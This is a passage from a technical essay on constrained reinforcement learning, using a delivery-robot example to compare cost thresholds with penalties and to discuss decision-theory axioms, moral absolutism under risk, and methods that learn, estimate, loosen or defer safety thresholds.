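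## Does choosing a threshold mean trading rule-breaking for reward?

An operator who gives the delivery robot a threshold of 0.5 has said how often it may enter the pedestrian zone, but nothing about what a crossing is worth. Yet the robot gives up a return of 4 for every crossing it avoids, just as it might if someone had fixed that price. A critic could conclude that the operator has put a price on endangering pedestrians without admitting it. In premises, the argument is:

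1. The best policy at a threshold d is also a best policy for an agent that pays some price λ* per unit of cost.
2. When the threshold binds, that price is positive and finite.
3. Anyone who accepts the threshold accepts the choices it leads to.
4. So anyone who accepts the threshold has agreed to trade rule-breaking for reward at the price λ*.

If this is right, a threshold and a penalty express the same trade, so anyone who objects to giving the robot a penalty of 4 per crossing should object just as much to giving it a limit of 0.5.

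### Whether there is a price

A threshold usually has a corresponding penalty, a fixed amount of reward subtracted for each unit of cost. If some policy stays strictly below the threshold and the agent may mix policies, the best constrained policy is also optimal under some such penalty. The exceptions are fairly special. If a robot must keep to one route, there may be no penalty that makes it choose the canal. If it can fine-tune its speed, there may be no finite penalty that keeps it out of the zone entirely. A threshold that no policy can meet has no corresponding penalty.

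But being optimal at a given price is a weak property, because other policies can tie for the best score. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so she has no immediate reason to randomise. She should still randomise, because Bob could change his strategy to exploit any other habit. Similarly, the limit gives the robot a reason to keep its crossings down to 0.5, but a price of 4 does not. An operator who cared only about the price would be equally happy with a crossing on every trip.

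Some thresholds also fit a range of prices. At d = 1, the price can be anything from 0.5 to 4. At d = 0, it can be anything from 4 upwards, so an observer can infer only that the operator values avoiding a crossing at 4 or more. Someone who wouldn't permit a crossing for any amount of reward would also choose d = 0, so the critic has no grounds for picking the smallest price that fits. The argument therefore works only against positive thresholds.

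### Accepting a limit and choosing a price

The weaker part of the argument is the step from accepting a threshold to agreeing to a price. Suppose three operators all set d = 1:

- Ana works from the HSE's upper limit on public risk, before anyone has trained a robot.
- Ben trains robots at a dozen thresholds, plots their returns, and picks 1 because the return climbs steeply up to that point and slowly after it.
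- Chloe starts as Ana does, then looks at Ben's plot and leaves her threshold alone.

One way to tell what each of them has chosen is to ask what they would keep fixed if circumstances changed. If roadworks close the footpath, the price at d = 1 becomes 1.2. If the company doubles every reward instead, the price can be anything from 1 to 8. Ana would keep her threshold in both cases, because a crossing is as dangerous as before. Someone who had chosen a price would keep it and let the number of crossings change.

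Ben, by contrast, decided that a crossing was worth permitting for a return of 4 but not for 0.5, so the minimum return he would accept for a crossing is somewhere between the two. If the footpath closed, he would have to plot the curve again. It would now be a straight line with a slope of 1.2, and he would choose no crossings if his minimum was above 1.2 and five if it was below. Designers who loosen a threshold until the return looks acceptable are doing much the same as Ben, often without plotting anything.

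Chloe is harder to classify because she kept her limit knowing that tightening it to zero would halve the return. If she would have tightened it for a loss of only 0.01, the return influenced her decision even though she never changed the number. The HSE's duty to keep reducing risk below the upper limit requires this kind of comparison, so an operator who follows its guidance in full uses both a limit and a rough rate for trading risk against return.

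Economists make a similar inference about safety regulations. They divide the cost of a regulation by the number of deaths it prevents to get its cost per life saved. Suppose the robot's returns are in pounds and each crossing has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone. These thresholds then imply:

| Situation | Price per crossing | Implied price per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| d = 0.5, all routes open | £4 | £40 million |
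| d = 0.5, footpath closed | £1.20 | £12 million |
| d = 2, all routes open | £0.50 | £5 million |

Economists find large differences in the cost per life saved between real regulations too. Separate officials set these standards at different times and for different reasons, so it would be odd to conclude that a government thinks a life is worth far more in one industry than in another. The figures are still useful, because if one rule costs £40 million per life saved and another costs £5 million, loosening the first and tightening the second could save more lives for the same money, whether or not anyone had a price in mind.

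The critic is right that the consequences of a binding threshold can be expressed as an exchange rate between rule-breaking and reward, and right to ask the operator to look at them. But that doesn't mean the operator chose the rate. Ana, unlike Ben, can fairly say that she didn't.

### Whether safety has a saturation point

Ray and colleagues describe a saturation point below which further cuts in cost no longer matter. If such a point exists, it is a reason to think that a limit describes safety better than any fixed penalty per unit of cost. A designer who believes in it would give up a lot of reward to bring the cost down to the limit and none to bring it lower, whereas a fixed penalty gives every unit of cost the same weight.

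Some harms do behave like this. If the joint in a robot's finger recovers overnight from up to 25 steps of strain, a day with 20 steps is no better than a day with 25. But if each crossing has the same chance of injuring someone, cutting the average from 0.5 to 0.4 prevents as many injuries as cutting it from 5 to 4.9, so no threshold above zero is a natural choice.

Even when harm saturates, a limit on expected cost may be the wrong limit. A hand that strains its joint for 50 steps every other day and rests on the days between averages 25 steps a day, but it damages the joint each day it strains it. The joint's recovery is a reason to limit each day's actual strain. A limit on the average makes sense if the harm depends on the average, as with pollution in a lake that breaks it down at a steady rate.

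The evaluation rules that Ray and colleagues recommend also fit poorly with saturation. If two agents both meet the limit and have equal returns, the one with the lower average cost over all of training counts as better. They prefer this measure to one that counts only the excess over the limit, because equal costs typically mean "equal amounts of safety risk". If so, costs below the threshold also carry risk. They could reply that saturation applies to the finished agent and average cost to its training, but it isn't clear why a vase broken in training would matter more than one broken later.

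### Whether a safety requirement determines a penalty

They also claim that there is no invertible map, checkable before training, from a desired safety specification to the correct penalty. The part about invertibility is true even for an operator who knows everything about the environment. Thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8 both have a penalty of 4, so nobody could recover the threshold from the penalty.

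Whether anyone can work out the exchange rate between rule-breaking and reward before training depends on what they know. In the carbon-limited factory that Rawat simulates, an accountant could calculate it from the costs and emissions of the two energy sources. An operator with a complete table of routes can do the same for the delivery robot. Nobody has such a table for Safety Gym, so the claim that the rate can't be worked out before training holds there.

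The designer can estimate the map after training many agents, as Spoor and colleagues did. The claim therefore applies to Ana, who couldn't have chosen a trade-off she had no way of knowing, but not to Ben, who had seen the plot.

Ray and colleagues also expect rules to transfer between tasks better than rewards do. A cost function for striking a human is relevant whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for another. This is a good reason to keep the rule separate from the reward, but it supports keeping the same threshold only if the harm per unit of cost stays the same across tasks.

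### A threshold can rank policies in a way no price can

The threshold and the penalty on rule-breaking have so far given the same best policy. But they can rank the other policies differently, which is the clearest sign that a threshold isn't an ordinary exchange rate between rule-breaking and reward.

Ray and colleagues rank every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. With d = 1, the shortcut ranks below the detour because it has five crossings. But a robot that takes the shortcut on 20% of trips and the detour on the other 80% averages one crossing, which meets the limit, and its return of 5.2 ranks it above the detour, which has a return of 4. Under this ranking, replacing a fifth of the detours with shortcuts is an improvement, even though replacing all of them makes the policy worse.

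No fixed penalty for rule-breaking gives this ranking, because the shortcut scores below the detour only if the penalty is above 1.2, and the mixture scores above the detour only if it is below 1.2.

In decision theory, the threshold breaks the *independence* axiom, which requires that if you prefer one option to another, you still prefer it after adding the same chance of some third outcome to both. The operator prefers the detour to the shortcut, but adding an 80% chance of the detour to both reverses that preference. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a ranking of gambles matches the average of some numerical score only if it satisfies independence. The operator's ranking therefore can't come from maximising any expected score, even one that depends on everything that happens during a trip.

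Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, use this to test an idea from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. His reward hypothesis holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single reward. Bowling and colleagues show which axioms a goal has to satisfy for this to be true, and give a constrained problem that fails. An agent chooses L or R twice, and its constrained score must average at least zero:

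| Choices | Main score | Constrained score |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

An even mixture of RL and RR averages 0.5 on the main score and 0 on the constrained score. This satisfies the constraint, so the mixture ranks above LL, which breaks it. If the agent then mixes each option evenly with RR, both satisfy the constraint. The ranking reverses because the option containing LL now has the higher main score, 0.5 against 0.25.

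The two-state example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows the same thing in the agent's behaviour. How often the agent should move right from the left-hand state depends on how often it starts on the right, where it earns a surplus on the constrained score:

| Share of starts on the left | Best probability of moving right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 60% | 2/3 |
| 75% | 1/3 |
| 100% | 0 |

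The agent on the left has the same actions with the same consequences in every row. In an ordinary problem with one reward, some policy is best from every starting point, so the agent would never need to know how often it starts elsewhere. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a wider class of problems, which includes constrained ones, some problems can't be expressed by a fixed reward for each state and action.

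Ray and colleagues cite the reward hypothesis to support using constraints, because it suggests that cost functions can express a vast range of rules. Their argument is compatible with these results, since each rule may have its own suitable cost function even if no single function can replace the reward, the cost and the limit together.

#### Whether breaking independence is a mistake

The usual argument for independence is that people who break it can't stick to their own plans. Suppose the robot draws lots before a trip and gets the shortcut, which has five crossings. If the operator applies the limit of 1 to this trip alone, the robot has to take the detour. If the operator does this every time, the robot always takes the detour and gets a return of 4, although the operator preferred the plan with a return of 5.2. To get the higher return, the operator has to judge the policy as a whole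 and then not reconsider it trip by trip.

This objection is serious if the threshold is supposed to describe what the operator values, but much weaker if the threshold comes from outside. For example, a town council's permit for an average of one crossing per trip restricts what the operator may do, and an operator who wants only the highest return can follow it without inconsistency. The same is true of a promise to local residents.

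### Putting the rule first

A threshold of zero can avoid the problem with independence. Suppose the operator ranks policies by their expected number of crossings, and by return only when the crossings are equal. Adding the same chance of a third outcome to two policies changes their crossings and returns in the same way, so it never reverses the order. Philosophers call this ranking *lexical* because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

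The lexical ranking does break another of the four axioms, *continuity*. If you prefer A to B and B to C, continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B. Let A be a delivery by the detour, B a day in the depot, and C a delivery by the footpath. Under the lexical ranking, any mixture with even a one-in-a-billion chance of the footpath is worse than staying in the depot, so no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

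A positive threshold breaks continuity as well. At d = 1 the operator prefers the footpath to the detour and the detour to the shortcut. But the footpath already uses the whole allowance, so adding any chance of the shortcut breaks the limit. (Bowling and colleagues give an example of this too, but it contains a slip. They treat RR as infeasible, although their own table gives it a constrained score of 1. Replacing it with LR repairs the example.)

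Giving up continuity is easier to defend than giving up independence. In *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Martin Smith notes that many people would refuse to risk a severe harm for a minor benefit, however unlikely the harm, but he also shows why an infinite penalty is a poor way to express this. Suppose a doctor must give a dying patient one of three medicines, which have different chances of causing a fatal reaction. If death carries an infinite penalty, all three medicines have an expected value of minus infinity, so the doctor has no reason to choose the safest. A lexical ranking puts the safest first. During the roadworks, when every route has crossings, an infinite penalty would likewise give the robot no reason to prefer two crossings to seven.

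### Absolute rules and small risks

An operator who puts the rule first is in a similar position to a moral absolutist, who holds that certain acts are wrong whatever the consequences. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) gives the examples of Kant on breaking promises, Elizabeth Anscombe on knowingly punishing the innocent, and Robert Nozick, who described people's rights as *side constraints*, or limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Huemer adds that Nozick came close to retracting this absolutism in a footnote.

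Nozick's side constraints differ from the constraints in a constrained Markov decision process. Suppose crossing the zone once today to fetch a new sensor would prevent the robot from making five accidental crossings tomorrow. A robot that minimises total crossings would fetch the sensor. A side constraint would forbid today's crossing, because it restricts the agent's actions themselves, whatever the effect on the total. A rule that removes certain actions altogether, like a shield, is closer to what Nozick meant.

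Threshold deontology is a more moderate position, on which a rule holds until enough is at stake. Its threshold is an amount of benefit, whereas a cost threshold is an amount of rule-breaking. A robot with a cost threshold of zero would stay out of the zone even if it were carrying medicine worth 1,000. A robot with a penalty of 100 per crossing would stay out for ordinary parcels but cross for the medicine. A large fixed penalty therefore matches threshold deontology more closely than a cost threshold does.

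#### Risks that are acceptable one at a time

Absolutists also have to say what to do when they aren't sure whether an act would break the rule. Jackson and Smith raised this problem in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), and *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) summarises their case. A skier, who may or may not be acting on purpose, is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier.

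Huemer points out that forbidding every act with any chance of breaking the rule would rule out almost everything, since hardly any chance is exactly zero. A robot whose wheel might slip, for example, could never leave its depot. But if the rule applies only when a violation is certain, it will hardly ever apply. The natural compromise is to forbid acts whose risk exceeds some level, such as 5%.

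Risks add up, which is a problem for the compromise. Suppose two skiers on different slopes each threaten ten people, and each has a 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one is within the limit, but shooting both has a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which exceeds it. So each shooting is permissible whether or not the other takes place, but doing both is wrong. Huemer considers this paradoxical and credits the argument to Jackson and Smith, among others.

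An absolutist could reply that the limit applies to the whole series of acts. Huemer answers with the example of a criminal court. Suppose the highest acceptable risk of punishing an innocent person is 1%, and the court convicts only when the chance of innocence is 1 in 100,000, a thousandth of that limit. After a million such convictions, it will almost certainly have punished someone innocent, and the expected number is ten. Applying the limit to the series would therefore prohibit practically any system of criminal justice. It would also make the evidence needed to convict one defendant depend on how many other people had already been tried.

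#### A million deliveries

A cost threshold avoids the paradox because it limits an average. Two trips that each average 0.01 crossings together still average 0.01 per trip. But the total number of crossings can keep growing as the robots make more trips. If each trip independently has a 1% chance of a single crossing, there is an even chance of at least one crossing after 69 trips and a 99% chance after 459. A hundred robots that each make 10,000 trips a year would make a million trips, with 10,000 expected crossings.

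A threshold of 0.01 allows an average of 10,000 crossings in a million trips, which may surprise an operator who thinks of 0.01 as "almost never". An operator who wants to expect only one crossing in a million trips would need a threshold of 0.000001. A 95% chance of no crossings in those trips would require a threshold of about 0.00000005.

Capping the yearly total instead brings back Huemer's problem. Once the robots have used up the year's allowance, a trip that was acceptable in January is forbidden in December, even though it is no more dangerous. People accept this for money or carbon budgets, but it is harder to justify for injuries, because someone a robot might hit in January has as much claim to protection as someone it might hit in December.

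Another option is to limit the risk to each individual, as the HSE's figures do. Huemer shows that this can go badly wrong when it is the only rule. He imagines a soldier who can end a just war in any of three ways, with a limit of 10% on the risk of killing any particular innocent person:

| Tactic | Highest risk to any one innocent person | Expected innocent deaths | Within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
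| Shoot one man who may be a non-combatant | 10.1% | 0.101 | No |
| Bomb a building of 500 people, who may all be non-combatants | 10% | 50 | Yes |
| Destroy one of ten cities at random, each with a million non-combatants | 10% | 1,000,000 | Yes |

The individual limit rules out only the least harmful of the three tactics. A cost threshold does better here, because a limit on expected deaths ranks the tactics in the right order. That limit would still allow the operator to concentrate all the risk on a few people, so an operator who wants to prevent both high expected deaths and concentrated risk needs both limits.

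#### Ignoring very small risks

Martin Smith tries to defend lexical rules by allowing people to disregard risks below a certain level, an idea he takes from *Moral priorities under risk* (2020). This lets someone drive to a pharmacy to buy painkillers for a friend, despite the tiny chance of a fatal accident. He then raises a difficulty involving 10 million identical pills, of which one is poisonous and the rest cure headaches. If risks below 1 in 5 million don't count, it is acceptable to give a friend one of these pills. It would also be acceptable to make the same decision 10 million times, and then someone would certainly die.

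His solution is to define negligible risks by how abnormal the bad outcome would be rather than how improbable. This distinction is attractive for the delivery robot. A crossing caused by a broken wheel would be abnormal, but a robot that takes the footpath on one trip in a hundred because its threshold allows it is working as designed. The operator could then disregard the risk of a broken wheel but count every crossing that the robot plans, however rare.

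A rule against only intended crossings works in a similar way. Huemer doubts that limiting a rule to intended harm solves the problem for absolutists, since a person can intentionally harm someone who has some chance of being innocent. Similarly, an engineer can check that the robot never chooses a street marked as pedestrian, but if there is a 1% chance that the map is out of date, the operator still has to decide whether 1% is too high.

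#### Giving a violation a finite weight

Huemer prefers to give each violation a large but finite weight W, so that a probability p of a violation has weight p × W. He argues that this still allows rights to be extremely important, and he sees no evidence for absolutism strong enough to outweigh its problems with risk. In constrained reinforcement learning, W corresponds to a fixed penalty coefficient.

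Penalizing each violation works surprisingly well for the delivery robot. With a penalty of 100, the footpath scores −92, so the robot never chooses it. A one-in-a-billion chance of a slipping wheel lowers the detour's score by only 0.0000001, so the robot still makes its deliveries. A threshold of zero would keep it in the depot, and a threshold of 0.01 would let it take the footpath 10,000 times in a million trips, for a total gain of 40,000. An operator who sets a penalty can therefore end up with fewer deliberate crossings than one who sets a small positive threshold to avoid deciding how much reward would justify a violation.

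The penalty has to be the right size, though, and it has to be rescaled whenever the rewards are. If a programmer multiplied every reward by 100, a penalty of 100 would no longer keep the robot off the footpath, while a threshold of 0.01 would still limit it to using the footpath on one trip in a hundred.

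## Methods that learn, adjust or postpone the threshold

A fixed penalty or threshold requires someone to choose a number before training starts. To avoid this, researchers have tried having agents infer a limit from what people do or say, estimate it from their surroundings, loosen it in return for a penalty, or leave it for someone to set after training. People still make a choice in every case, but it may be a set of labels or a formula instead of a numerical limit.

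### Learning a rule from demonstrations

Suppose the delivery robot's operator has never written down a rule but employs a human courier who behaves well. Inverse constrained learning tries to recover the courier's rule from recordings of her trips. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) developed a version for rules that hold on average, such as "use at most three units of energy per trip". They assume the reward is known, so if the expert passes up a profitable action, that counts as evidence of a rule against it.

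The method alternates between two steps. It first finds the best policy whose cost, under the current cost function, is at most a threshold β. It then changes the cost function to raise the cost of the policies found so far, while keeping the expert's cost at or below β. A policy that earns more reward than the expert eventually becomes infeasible, and the search stops when the learned policy behaves like the expert.

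#### Why someone has to fix the threshold first

The method learns the cost function but not the threshold β, because behaviour isn't enough to determine both. Multiplying the cost and the threshold by the same positive number leaves the same policies feasible, so no number of recordings could show whether the courier has a limit of 0.5 with a cost of 1 per crossing or a limit of 5 with a cost of 10. If every trip counts equally, the operator can also subtract 0.5 from the cost of each trip and set the limit to zero.

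Gaurav and colleagues therefore fix β in advance. They point out that this loses no generality if the learned cost can take any value. In their experiments, however, the neural network only outputs costs between 0 and 1, so it can't always rescale them to compensate for a different β.

The experiments used thresholds of 0.99, 2.99 and 5.99 in two small grid worlds. With a higher threshold, the method gave high costs to more combinations of position and action, and the learned cost function was further from the true one. The evidence for this is maps of the learned costs, averaged over five training runs, not numerical results. The effect probably occurs because a threshold of 5.99 lets the expert visit high-cost squares several times, so the method can raise the cost of squares that the true rule allows.

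An operator who already knows that the cost is the number of crossings can learn more from the courier. If she averages 0.5 crossings by mixing the detour and the footpath, her limit is probably 0.5. But if she always takes the footpath because she prefers a single route, any limit from 1 to just below 5 would explain her behaviour. If she always takes the shortcut, she may have no rule.

#### A cost function that fits but is wrong

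Rescaling isn't the only problem. To prove that an idealised version of their method works, Gaurav and colleagues use a cost proportional to the reward:

cost = reward × β / (the expert's expected return).

Under this cost function, the expert's cost is exactly β, and any policy that earns more than the expert breaks the limit. The function is adequate for the proof, but it is a very poor description of what the expert cares about.

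Suppose the courier always takes the footpath, and β is 1. The detour then has a cost of 0.5, the footpath 1 and the shortcut 1.25. The learned rule amounts to a limit of 8 on the average return. A robot following it could take the shortcut on two trips in three and the detour on the rest, which also gives an average return of 8 but averages 3.3 crossings. If the town then opened a new route with a return of 9 and no crossings, the robot could not use it on every trip without breaking the rule.

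The practical version of the method did much better than this in tests in four simple simulated environments. Its mean squared error was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with between 0.11 and 0.31 for two earlier methods. The researchers could measure this error only because they had written the rules themselves and so knew the true cost.

They also used about 100 recorded car journeys on German motorways, where nobody had written down the drivers' rule. The learned cost function required a longer gap to the car in front at higher speeds: about 60 to 80 metres at 20 metres per second, and 125 to 150 metres at close to 40 metres per second. That is sensible, but the rule is based on how these particular drivers behave, so it would have permitted following too closely if they had all done so.

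The designer therefore sets the threshold by choosing which expert the robot imitates. The expert's skill at the task also matters. Gaurav and colleagues expect that, given poor demonstrations, their method would learn constraints that make those demonstrations look optimal. If the courier has never discovered the footpath, the robot may learn that using it is forbidden.

### Learning a limit from people's judgements

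People who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to say which of two attempts was safer. Li and colleagues, who ran the experiment with a shared threshold of 20, learn a cost function from such comparisons and from a label of "safe" or "unsafe" for each episode. The threshold for the learned cost is always zero. The labels effectively set the true threshold, because an episode is safe if its true cost is at or below it.

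The standard approach treats σ(Ĉ) as the probability that an episode with learned cost Ĉ is unsafe, as Safe RLHF does for answers. This trains the cost function to put each episode on the correct side of zero, but the agent's constraint is on the average cost, which also depends on how far each episode's cost is from zero.

Suppose the true threshold is 20, and eight of ten episodes have a cost of 10 while the other two have a cost of 70. The true average is 22, so the policy exceeds the threshold. A learned cost of −1 for the safe episodes and 3.5 for the unsafe ones classifies all ten correctly, but the average learned cost is −0.1, so the policy passes.

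Li and colleagues add what they call a dead zone by replacing σ(Ĉ) with σ(Ĉ − δ) for episodes labelled unsafe, where δ is positive. This pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes further above zero. If that cost rises from 3.5 to 4.5 in the example, the average becomes 0.1 and the policy fails the constraint, as it should.

The method also favours cost functions with more spread-out values, so that the agent gets a clearer signal about which behaviour to change. During training, it collects new labels for some of the agent's episodes and adjusts δ until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the labelled share.

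#### Results on six robot tasks

Each method could use 20,000 simulated judgements. Li and colleagues used 18,000 of them before the agent started training and 2,000 during training. The table compares their method with the standard approach and with an agent that observes the true costs:

| Task | True threshold | True cost: standard | True cost: dead zone | Return: standard | Return: dead zone | Return: true costs known |
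|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 26.97 | 18.50 | 24.26 | 23.41 | 23.50 |
| Push | 35 | 41.85 | 34.86 | 4.09 | 3.20 | 4.77 |
| Button | 40 | 50.78 | 37.51 | 9.01 | 8.73 | 8.96 |
| Cheetah | 5 | 5.58 | 4.66 | 2,494 | 2,367 | 2,619 |
| Walker | 5 | 4.91 | 4.62 | 2,807 | 2,659 | 3,057 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.89 | 4.85 | 5,948 | 5,247 | 5,876 |

The dead-zone method kept the average cost below the true threshold on all six tasks, while the standard approach did so only on the walker task. The extra safety reduced the return only slightly on the goal and button tasks, but on the push task it left the agent with a return one-third lower than that of an agent that knew the true costs.

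A cost function that classifies episodes accurately doesn't guarantee that the agent trained with it will meet the threshold. In the button task, the standard cost function correctly classified about 82% of episodes and the dead-zone version about 80%, but only the agent trained with the dead-zone version met the threshold.

Without the 2,000 later judgements, the agent exceeded both thresholds, with a true cost of 22.70 in the goal task and 37.48 in the push task. A company that labels only old recordings could therefore end up with an agent that breaks the limit those labels were meant to express.

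Li and colleagues also tried their method on a small language model, using human preferences from the Safe RLHF dataset. A second language model, used as a judge, chose its answers for harmlessness 82.1% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the Safe RLHF method. This suggests the method can work with human judgements, but it doesn't show whether the model met a limit that the people who gave the preferences would have accepted.

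#### What the people are choosing

In the robot experiments, a program produced the labels from a threshold that the researchers had already chosen, so the learned limit still came from them. If people had done the labelling, the limit would have depended on which people did it. Customers waiting for parcels may call a trip safe when people who walk through the pedestrian zone would not. The method also assumes that the judgements are consistent and free of noise, which is unlikely even with one labeller.

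The people who give the labels can also mean something different by them than the method assumes. Suppose they label trips with up to three crossings safe and all others unsafe. The method turns this into a limit of 3 on the average number of crossings per trip, which lets the robot take the shortcut on half of its trips, even though the labellers called those trips unsafe.

Some technical settings also remain, and like the safety bias in SB-TRPO, they affect how safe the agent is without corresponding to any number of violations. Starting δ at 2 instead of 1 made the agent too cautious. Multiplying the weight on spread-out costs by ten cut the goal task's return from 23.4 to 6.5.

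### Estimating a threshold from the environment

Sometimes the threshold already exists, but the agent isn't given it. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (Zuo and He, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car entering a country with different traffic laws and a trial of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. In the paper's model, the agent receives a reward, a cost and a noisy reading of the threshold after each action.

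The agent averages its recent readings. At episode t it uses the last γt episodes, where γ is a fraction that the designer chooses, so the window grows as learning goes on. With high probability, the error for a particular state and action at a given step is at most

ζ = H √(4 ln(mSAHT/p) / N), or H if that is smaller,

where H is the number of steps in an episode, m the number of constraints, S and A the numbers of states and actions, T the number of episodes, p the permitted chance of error, and N the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state within the window.

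This bound shrinks slowly. With one constraint, ten states, three actions, ten steps, 10,000 episodes and p = 0.05, the agent needs about 7,200 readings to estimate the threshold to within a tenth of its possible range.

#### Erring on one side or the other

The agent can then assume that the true threshold is at the strict end of the likely range or at the lenient end. Zuo and He call these the pessimistic and optimistic settings. For example, if the delivery robot estimates a limit of 0.5 crossings with an error of up to 0.2, the pessimistic setting gives a limit of 0.3 and a return of 5.2, while the optimistic setting gives a limit of 0.7 and a return of 6.8. The designer can also blend the two settings with a number τ between 0 and 1, where 0 is fully pessimistic and 1 is fully optimistic.

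Zuo and He measure two totals over T episodes. The reward regret is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy that meets the true threshold, and the violation is how far the agent falls on the wrong side of that threshold. They prove that in both settings each total grows roughly in proportion to √T, the same rate as for an earlier algorithm that knows the threshold. The average regret and violation per episode therefore shrink roughly as 1/√T, so halving them takes about four times as many episodes.

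This guarantee is useful, but it still allows many violations during learning, because episodes on the safe side of the threshold count as negative and can cancel out episodes on the wrong side. For example, at a threshold of 0.5, a robot that averages 1 crossing per episode for 1,000 episodes and none for the next 1,000 has a total violation of zero.

Zuo and He conclude that the pessimistic setting produces fewer violations and a lower return than the optimistic setting. One would expect this, but their theorems give only upper limits on the two totals, which don't show how the settings would compare in practice.

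The proof for the pessimistic setting also assumes that some policy does strictly better than the pessimistic threshold. This assumption looks hard to satisfy at the start, when the error margin is as large as the highest total any policy could score.

#### When the limit changes

Zuo and He want the agent to follow thresholds that change over time, so they use a window, which drops old readings that a full average would keep. But if the window keeps growing, the estimate can still lag behind a change. Suppose γ is 0.5, and the town cuts its limit from 0.5 to 0.1 crossings at episode 9,000. At episode 10,000, the robot averages readings from the last 5,000 episodes, 80% of which come from before the change. Its estimate is about 0.42, more than four times the new limit.

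An agent can estimate a threshold only if its environment contains information about that threshold. A self-driving car can detect the speed limit from a sign because a public authority has already chosen the limit. In a drug trial, doctors can observe which doses cause harm, but someone still has to decide how much harm to accept.

### Loosening the threshold for a charge

A designer who has a limit in mind, but would give some of it up for a large enough gain, can say so in the problem itself. Dongsheng Ding, Zhengyan Huan and Alejandro Ribeiro developed this idea in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The designer states a starting threshold d₀ and a charge h(ξ) for loosening it by an amount ξ. In its simplest form, with one cost, the agent then chooses its policy and the amount of loosening together:

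maximise J_r(π) − h(ξ) over all policies π and all ξ ≥ 0, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d₀ + ξ.

For any given ξ, the best policy earns V(d₀ + ξ), so the problem comes down to finding the point on the return–cost curve where the return minus the charge is highest. If the curve and the charge are both smooth there, and some loosening is worthwhile, then

h′(ξ) = V′(d₀ + ξ) = λ*.

The threshold moves until loosening it slightly further would add as much penalty as return. Where the curve of return against threshold has a kink, the penalty per unit of loosening only has to lie between the slopes on either side.

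#### The three routes again

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot starts from a threshold of zero and applies a penalty of aξ² for loosening it by ξ, where a is positive. The penalty then grows at a rate of 2aξ per crossing, so each additional crossing adds more to it than the last. On the original three routes, the return rises by 4 per crossing up to a threshold of 1 and by 0.5 per crossing from there to 5.

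| a | Threshold the robot settles on | Return | Charge | Return minus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 8.75 | 0.625 | 8.125 |

When a is 4, the robot loosens the threshold until 8ξ equals 4, at ξ = 0.5. When a is 1, it stops at the bend, where ξ = 1. The penalty there rises by 2 per unit of loosening, which is less than the 4 per unit the robot gains before the bend but more than the 0.5 per unit it would gain after it. The robot stops at 1 for any a between 0.25 and 2, so the operator doesn't need a precise value of a to get that result.

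A rising charge can produce an average of half a crossing per trip. A fixed penalty of 4 can't do this reliably because it makes the detour and the footpath equally good for the robot. The rising charge breaks this tie because it applies to the average number of crossings. If the operator instead charged for the square of the crossings on each trip separately, the robot would again do best by always taking the same route, or the two routes would tie.

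The charge also helps when no route can meet the threshold. During the roadworks, when every route had at least two crossings, a fixed threshold of 1 made λ grow forever. If the operator starts from 1 and charges 4ξ², the threshold rises to 2, the robot takes the detour, which is the safest route available, and the optimal λ is 8. The operator can see from the charge of 4 how far the detour exceeds the original limit.

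#### Who sets the exchange rate

The operator has now stated how much return would justify more crossings. Anyone who objects to trading crossings for reward can dispute the charge directly, which is harder when a threshold only implies the trade. But the number of crossings again depends on things that have nothing to do with pedestrians. With a = 4, doubling every reward raises the threshold from 0.5 to 1, and closing the footpath lowers it to 0.15.

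An operator who derived a limit from the risk to pedestrians would not want it to move for these reasons. One compromise is to make the penalty for loosening the threshold infinite above a certain point. For example, the robot could loosen its threshold from 0.01 towards 1 at a rising penalty, but never beyond 1. This would resemble the HSE's approach more closely than a threshold alone would, because the operator would have an upper limit and a reason to stay below it. The operator would also have to choose the starting point, the upper limit and the penalties in between.

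### Leaving the threshold until deployment

Other methods train an agent that can work at many thresholds, so that users can set the threshold after deployment. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone whose available battery power depends on the day's charge. Retraining the drone every morning would be impractical.

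Two methods can take a new cost threshold after training. Constraint-conditioned policy optimisation gives the policy its threshold as an input and estimates how well the policy would do at thresholds it hasn't trained on. The Constrained Decision Transformer learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, using a model that predicts the next item in a sequence.

#### Switching between a bold policy and a careful one

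Chemingui and colleagues' own method, CAPS, also learns from recorded episodes. In its main version, it trains one policy to maximise reward and another to minimise cost, without using any threshold. At each step after deployment, both policies propose an action, and CAPS applies two rules:

1. Keep an action only if the cost so far, plus the estimated cost of taking that action and behaving as safely as possible afterwards, is within the threshold.
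2. Of the remaining actions, take the one with the higher estimated return. If none remain, take the one with the lower estimated cost.

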